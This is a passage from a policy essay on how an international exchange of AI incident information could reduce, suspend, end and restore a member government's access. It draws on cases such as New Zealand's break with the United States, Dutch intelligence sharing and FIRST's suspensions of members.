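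If the answers are unconvincing, technical staff from both sides should go through a few cases together, as the three institutes did with their mathematics scores. A partner that has become worse at detecting incidents may need money or training more than criticism. If the two sides still disagree, a third government that both accept could examine the files and advise the board privately. The board should let the partner reply before it considers restricting the partner's access.

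This process could take months, and receivers need protection in the meantime. The shared body can mark the country's recent figures "unconfirmed" and stop treating a lack of reports from it as evidence that a product is safe. It should do this for any partner that misses two nil reports in a row, whatever the reason, so that the label is not an accusation.

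## Reducing, suspending and restoring a partner's access

If a partner cannot explain its missing reports, or investigators trace a leak to one of its ministries, the other members have to decide what it should still receive. Expelling it would protect future files, but would also end the partner's reports to the others and leave its hospitals without warnings about attacks that could spread abroad. Members therefore need steps between full access and none, and should agree on them before any partner is under suspicion.

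Under originator control, any government can already stop sending its own files without a vote. The common procedure would cover what the shared body sends from its archive, and governments could follow the same steps when they individually decide to share less.

### Five levels of access

| Level | Trigger | Who decides | Notice | Partner still owes | Partner still receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
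| Normal access | It meets its duties | No decision needed | None | All reports, contributions and confidentiality | Alerts, the index and files in its compartments |
| Case-by-case release | Missing reports it cannot explain, or a new law that weakens secrecy | The shared body's director | None, but written reasons within 7 days | The same | Alerts, the index and files approved one at a time |
| Alerts only | A confirmed leak or forbidden use | Two-thirds of the other members | 14 days to reply, with files on hold | The same | Alerts and repair instructions |
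| Suspension | Repeated leaks or forbidden use, or deliberately false reports, as found by an independent panel | Two-thirds of the other members | 30 days, with files on hold | Alerts about dangers to other countries, and confidentiality | Alerts about dangers that could reach it, but no vote |
| Exit | Its own choice | The partner | 12 months | Reports until it leaves, evidence about earlier incidents, and lasting confidentiality | The same alerts as under suspension |

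In a ten-member exchange, six of the other nine members would have to agree before a partner lost more than case-by-case access. The director can act alone only at the mildest level, where a mistake does little damage and is easy to correct.

These levels follow from the earlier rule for deciding what to share. In that rule's invented example, the attack description was worth sending only if the chance of a leak or misuse was below 10% (a benefit of 10 divided by a harm of 100), and the alert only if that chance was below 40%. A less detailed alert, written so that the shared body could publish it, might have a benefit of 6 and a harm of 5, so it would be worth sending even to a partner that was certain to leak it. The next table assumes that each item stays sensitive for two years.

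| Estimated annual risk | Risk over two years | Attack description | Ordinary alert | Publishable alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8% | Send | Send | Send |
| 20% | 36% | Withhold | Send | Send |
| 50% | 75% | Withhold | Withhold | Send |

When officials trust their foreign counterparts but not the ministers above them, sharing quietly and asking them not to pass anything to those ministers is probably unworkable, according to RUSI's *The War on American Intelligence* (2025), which advises Britain on its ties with Washington. The request would put the American officials in a difficult position and appear to confirm their leaders' complaints about a disloyal bureaucracy. RUSI suggests withholding some reports altogether and sending finished assessments, which usually obscure their sources.

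### Whether alerts should ever stop

An attack can pass through a suspended partner's computers to reach other members, so warning that partner protects them too. Alerts also keep technical staff in contact, and a later government will need those contacts if it wants to return. A supplier cannot use guaranteed alerts as leverage, the way Washington used its warnings to Ukraine.

Dutch law already makes a similar exception. The civilian and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) may send data to a foreign service with which they have no relationship if there is an urgent reason, such as signs of a terrorist attack in that service's country, according to *Appendix I to the review report on the AIVD and MIVD* (2018) by their oversight committee, CTIVD. A minister must approve each case. That would be too slow for an AI agent spreading between networks, so an exchange should give its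 duty officer standing permission.

When American agencies learn that someone intends to kill people, they have a duty to warn the intended victims, and they have applied this duty to adversaries. In March 2024, two years into the full-scale war in Ukraine, the United States warned Russia that terrorists might attack a large gathering in Moscow. President Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings as blackmail. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall. Warnings can evidently continue when relations are very bad, but a government that distrusts the sender may not act on them.

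A permanent minimum of access faces real objections. A government could stop reporting and still receive the alerts, which may be most of what it wanted. A hostile government could also learn from an alert that someone had noticed its operation, or its hackers could use the flaw described in an alert before others fixed it. Sanctions might also forbid the shared body from sending anything to a partner.

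Alerts are worth guaranteeing even to a partner whose access has been reduced, with one exception. Free riding is tolerable, because sending an extra copy of an alert takes almost no effort and the partner still loses the technical files. Publishing the alert avoids many legal problems, since American export controls generally exclude published information. The exception is that if there is evidence that the partner's own agencies are behind an incident, the duty officer should be able to delay its alert until the other members have protected themselves, because the alert could tip off the attacker. The officer should record the reasons for the board.

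### New Zealand's long way back

New Zealand elected a Labour government in July 1984 that had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports. The United States, its ally under the ANZUS treaty with Australia, would not say which of its ships carried them. When the United States asked to send the destroyer USS Buchanan for an exercise in March 1985, Prime Minister David Lange's government refused. The State Department said on 4 February that it was considering its response, and later that month the United States greatly reduced defence and intelligence cooperation with New Zealand, according to EBSCO.

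The dispute had nothing to do with how New Zealand handled secrets. Although the Heritage Foundation's *Dealing with Wayward New Zealand* took Washington's side, it reported that New Zealand's military capability had declined because the country could not make up for the lost intelligence and training. It is less clear how much cooperation stopped. The journalist Nicky Hager argued in his 1996 book *Secret Power* that cooperation on intercepted communications largely continued despite the public break.

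The dispute outlasted a change of government. The National Party won the 1990 election but kept the nuclear-ship ban, which had become popular. AFP (2005) reported that Washington was still withholding military and intelligence cooperation, with exceptions such as preparations for deployments to Afghanistan. Those exceptions suggest that the two countries could have worked together more widely without settling the dispute.

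Relations officially began to improve when Prime Minister Helen Clark visited President George W. Bush in 2007, according to ADST, an American association that records diplomatic history. The two countries signed a declaration of partnership in Wellington in 2010. NAPSNet Policy Forum's *Nuclear-free New Zealand after Panetta comes calling* (2012) describes a visit by the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, to announce that military and intelligence cooperation would resume. A leaked American cable says intelligence sharing had fully resumed by August 2009, so it may have been restored three years before the public announcement.

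The United States lifted other restrictions more slowly. Panetta first let New Zealand's warships visit American bases case by case, and the general restriction ended the following year, according to DVIDS's *U.S., New Zealand Announce Expanded Defense Cooperation*. In 2016 an American warship entered New Zealand waters for the first time in 30 years, according to Marett, an Australian naval officer. ADST considers the ANZUS alliance fully restored, but the United States has never formally lifted the 1986 suspension of its treaty obligations to New Zealand.

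The United States and New Zealand took about 27 years to publicly restore full cooperation, and New Zealand never changed the policy that had caused the break. The United States had tied access to a single concession that was politically impossible for any New Zealand government, and had set no date for officials to review whether the restriction still served a purpose. An AI exchange should review every restriction at least every six months, and should not let members use access to the common archive as leverage in disputes about trade or defence.

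### The Netherlands looks at each case

The Dutch services were still sharing information with the United States in April 2025, despite warnings from former intelligence officials, according to DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025). By October, the heads of both services had told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they were sharing less, according to DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025).

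Peter Reesink of the MIVD confirmed that his service sometimes no longer shared information with the Americans. Erik Akerboom of the AIVD said that his service decided case by case what to share, and that both services were alert to the politicisation of intelligence and to human rights violations. The two chiefs would not say which subjects they had restricted, and neither could rule out that raw data about Dutch citizens still reached the United States. Esgueva's *Netherlands’ Reduction of Intel Sharing with U.S. Reflects Larger Trend* describes the change as replacing automatic exchanges, but the chiefs' quoted remarks are less specific.

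The Dutch also had other partners. Akerboom said that a group of northern European services, including those of Britain, Germany, France and Poland, was exchanging more information, including some raw data, because of the war in Ukraine. According to Deutsch of Reuters, Reesink said in April 2026 that the Netherlands still had a strong relationship with the United States but that European agencies wanted to rely less on unpredictable US politics.

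So far this looks like a successful use of the second level. The Dutch became more careful without a public break, and kept the option of relaxing again. But nobody outside the services can tell how much the Dutch withheld, or whether the Americans responded by sending less.

### Britain, Colombia and the boats

In September 2025 American forces began deadly attacks on boats in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said were carrying drugs. According to Just Security, three legal scholars considered it sensible for allies to narrow the intelligence they shared, because providing intelligence that facilitated the strikes could itself be unlawful.

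CNN reported on 11 November that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug boats because it thought the strikes on them were illegal. The same day, Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, ordered his country's law-enforcement intelligence to suspend all dealings with American security agencies "as long as missile attacks on boats in the Caribbean continue". A letter from House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) quotes both the report and the order.

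| Country | What officials said publicly | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Both service chiefs said they sometimes withheld information | Which subjects, and how much |
| Britain | London declined to comment; the US secretary of state called CNN's report false | Whether sharing about the boats stopped |
| Colombia | The president ordered a complete suspension; his ministers said two days later that cooperation would continue | Whether any agency stopped sharing |

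In March 2026, the Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* still said only that Britain, Colombia and Canada "may have" stopped or adjusted their intelligence sharing about the boats.

If the report about Britain is true, its restriction was better designed than Petro's, because it withheld only information that could contribute to the strikes while the two countries continued to share everything else. Petro's order would also have stopped cooperation on kidnappings and cocaine laboratories, which may be why his ministers retreated so quickly. But the order did state clearly what would end the suspension, as every restriction should.

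The publicity also allowed the House Democrats to ask the director of national intelligence to assess the damage and explain how she would limit it, though they stressed that they did not know whether the reports were true. They would not have known to ask about a quiet restriction. Whenever an exchange lowers a country's access, it could tell that country's oversight body without disclosing any sensitive files.

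### FIRST suspends members it had no complaint about

FIRST suspended Huawei in September 2019, four months after the United States restricted exports to the company, and said it had no choice under the rules. In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended every member team from Russia and Belarus, whether or not the team had broken a rule.

Critics of both decisions argued that they weakened everyone's defences. Telecoms companies in many countries used Huawei's equipment, so their security teams still needed to hear about its flaws. Criminals also use hacked computers in Russia to attack people elsewhere, and a Russian team may be best placed to shut those computers down. These critics thought incident responders should keep working together across front lines, as doctors do.

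There were also serious reasons to suspend the Russian teams. Their government could order them to hand over what they learned, and Ukrainian teams under attack could hardly discuss their weaknesses in the same meetings. Suspension protected those discussions, but the harm it did is hard to measure because engineers can still privately contact people they know. Newcomers have no such contacts.

FIRST could have addressed both concerns by removing the teams from confidential discussions while keeping a public list of their emergency contacts and sending them publishable alerts. An AI exchange with legal immunity would be freer to do this than an American non-profit.

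### Triggers based on conduct or character

Members can agree in advance that a leak, a missed report or a forbidden use will reduce a partner's access. Each government then knows which failures would reduce its access, and a panel can examine whether one occurred. But these triggers work only after something has gone wrong, and members may never discover a leak to a hostile intelligence service.

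Restricting access based on a government's character can protect files before a leak occurs. If a new president praises hackers and dismisses the officials who guard secrets, it would be foolish to wait for one. But a majority could use the same power to punish a government whose politics it disliked. Six members with similar politics could call any new government undemocratic and cut off its access to files while keeping its reports.

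The Dutch have tried to make such judgements systematic. Before their intelligence services work with a foreign service, they must assess in writing its democratic foundations, its country's respect for human rights, its professionalism and reliability, its legal powers and its data protection. They must reassess the relationship when circumstances change, which can lead them to increase or reduce cooperation. CTIVD wants ministers to approve these relationships, so that someone outside the service decides whether the risks are acceptable.

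Written criteria did not make the judgements consistent. CTIVD's *The AIVD and MIVD weighting notes for the international cooperation* (2018) examined more than 40 AIVD assessments and found that 24 lacked adequate support for at least one conclusion. In three of them, the AIVD described a service's democratic foundations in negative terms but still rated them sufficient. CTIVD's *Appendix II to the review report on the AIVD and MIVD* (2018) shows that the MIVD used almost identical reasoning about two countries' use of force but rated one "moderate" on human rights and the other "sufficient". Ten governments voting on each other are unlikely to be more consistent than one small service applying its own criteria to a few close partners.

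The AIVD was slow to respond even to strong evidence about a partner's conduct. In November 2017 it learned of compelling evidence that one partner was neither professional nor reliable. The following March it still approved an assessment that rated the partner sufficient on both counts, because staff had written the text earlier and wanted to clear the matter up first. The minister heard about the problem only in July 2018. By December the AIVD had reduced cooperation to a minimum, but the partner still took part in a shared database to which the AIVD contributed personal data.

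An exchange can avoid that delay by provisionally lowering a partner's access while it investigates, and it should apply each restriction to every channel. Dutch law has so far required assessments only for bilateral relationships. The government plans to extend this requirement to cooperation among several countries and hopes to have the new law in force by July 2028, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a record of written questions to the defence minister.

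Members could list in advance the institutional changes that would reduce a partner's access without suspending it. These should be changes that anyone can verify, such as a law that lets the police use shared files, the abolition of the oversight body, or an emergency contact office left empty for a month. After such a change, members should release information to that partner case by case and hold a review. A general judgement about a government's character should have no greater effect, and should lapse after six months unless the members renew it.

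| Trigger | Can members define it in advance? | Main danger | Furthest it should lower access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Yes | Reacts after the harm | Suspension |
| Institutional change | Mostly | Misses informal pressure on officials | Case-by-case release |
| Character | Hardly | Abuse by a majority | Case-by-case release, for six months |

Suspending the United States would still be impractical, because the other members would lose most of their information. They can, however, review each file they send it, as the Dutch do. RUSI likewise thinks Britain would be unwise to disengage, since even a weakened American intelligence community has enormous value and Britain depends on American satellites.

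### Leaving, and what the leaver keeps

Governments leave agreements more often than many lawyers once assumed. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, though this was few compared with the number of ratifications. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied about 200 withdrawals from international organisations since 1945. They found that states were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, or when others had already left, and that nationalism was not the main driver. A designer should therefore expect one departure to raise the risk of another, and should contact the remaining governments as soon as one gives notice that it will leave.

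If a treaty allows withdrawal without specifying how, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires at least twelve months' notice. That period is reasonable for an AI exchange too, but a partner that kept receiving every file for a year could build up a large archive before leaving. Once a partner gives notice, the shared body should send it only alerts, unless a sender approves a particular file. The partner would still have to report its own incidents until the day it leaves, although a hostile government might ignore that duty, as North Korea ignored its inspection duties.

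Notice to end an agreement should be easy to cancel. In August 2019, during a dispute over trade and wartime labour, South Korea gave Japan the required 90 days' notice that it would end their agreement on sharing military secrets. It suspended the notice hours before the agreement was due to expire. A new South Korean president took office in May 2022, and his government formally withdrew the notice in March 2023. It did not have to negotiate a new agreement or have a parliament ratify one, because the old one had never ended.

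Security agreements usually require both sides to protect what they have received even after the agreement ends. An AI exchange should set the same rule, with an end date for each file based on how long it will stay sensitive. This duty gives officials in a government that has left the exchange a legal reason to refuse a minister who wants to publish a file. It also gives other governments grounds to complain, and perhaps to claim compensation, but it cannot retrieve the information.

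A promise to return or destroy files is even weaker, because nobody can prove that no copy remains. Suppose 40 people in a ministry have read a file and each has a 1% chance of having kept a copy, in an email or a backup. The chance that at least one copy survives is 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Even without a copy, a skilled engineer may remember how an attack worked. A signed certificate of destruction is still worth demanding, because the official who signs it has to search for copies and take responsibility for the result.

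Precautions taken before a partner leaves protect files better than measures taken afterwards. The shared body can show its most sensitive files only on its own computers, so that a partner loses access when its account is closed, although someone could still photograph the screen. It can also change the wording slightly in each partner's copy, so that a leaked file can be traced to its source. Two partners could find the changes by comparing their copies, so this works best against a leaker who is careless or acts alone.

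### Letting a new government back in

The evidence a partner needs to regain access depends on why it lost it. If it stopped reporting, it should supply the missing reports and pass a few drills with planted cases. If it used information for a forbidden purpose, it should end that use and let an overseer confirm that it has stopped. After a leak, it should explain what happened and change who can read the files.

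Members learn very little by waiting to see whether a partner leaks again. Suppose a reliable partner has a 4% chance of leaking each year and an unreliable one 20%, and that members initially think the two equally likely. The chance that the partner is reliable rises from 50% to only 55% after one year without a leak, and to 71% after five. New laws, new staff and tighter controls are better evidence than years without a leak, and members can check them within months.

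A trial can then proceed in stages of perhaps three months each. The partner reports in full from the start, and in the first stage receives ordinary alerts and the index. In the second stage it also receives individually marked copies of files that would do limited harm if leaked. Normal access follows unless two-thirds of the other members vote to extend the trial. If restoration instead required everyone's consent, a single member with an old grievance could keep the partner out.

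Restoring access quickly matters because the cooperative government may not last. If a country alternates between hostile and cooperative governments every four years, taking three years to restore access leaves only one year of full cooperation in each cooperative term, while taking six months leaves three and a half years. Some returning partners will turn hostile again, so members should continue to judge how long each new file will stay sensitive.

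The new ministers should not have to condemn their predecessors or give way on an unrelated policy, since either could make returning too politically difficult at home. They may also inherit officials who did their best to keep the exchange working. The shared body should keep those officials' contact details and invite them to its public training throughout a suspension, so that someone in the ministry still knows how to file a report on the new government's first day.
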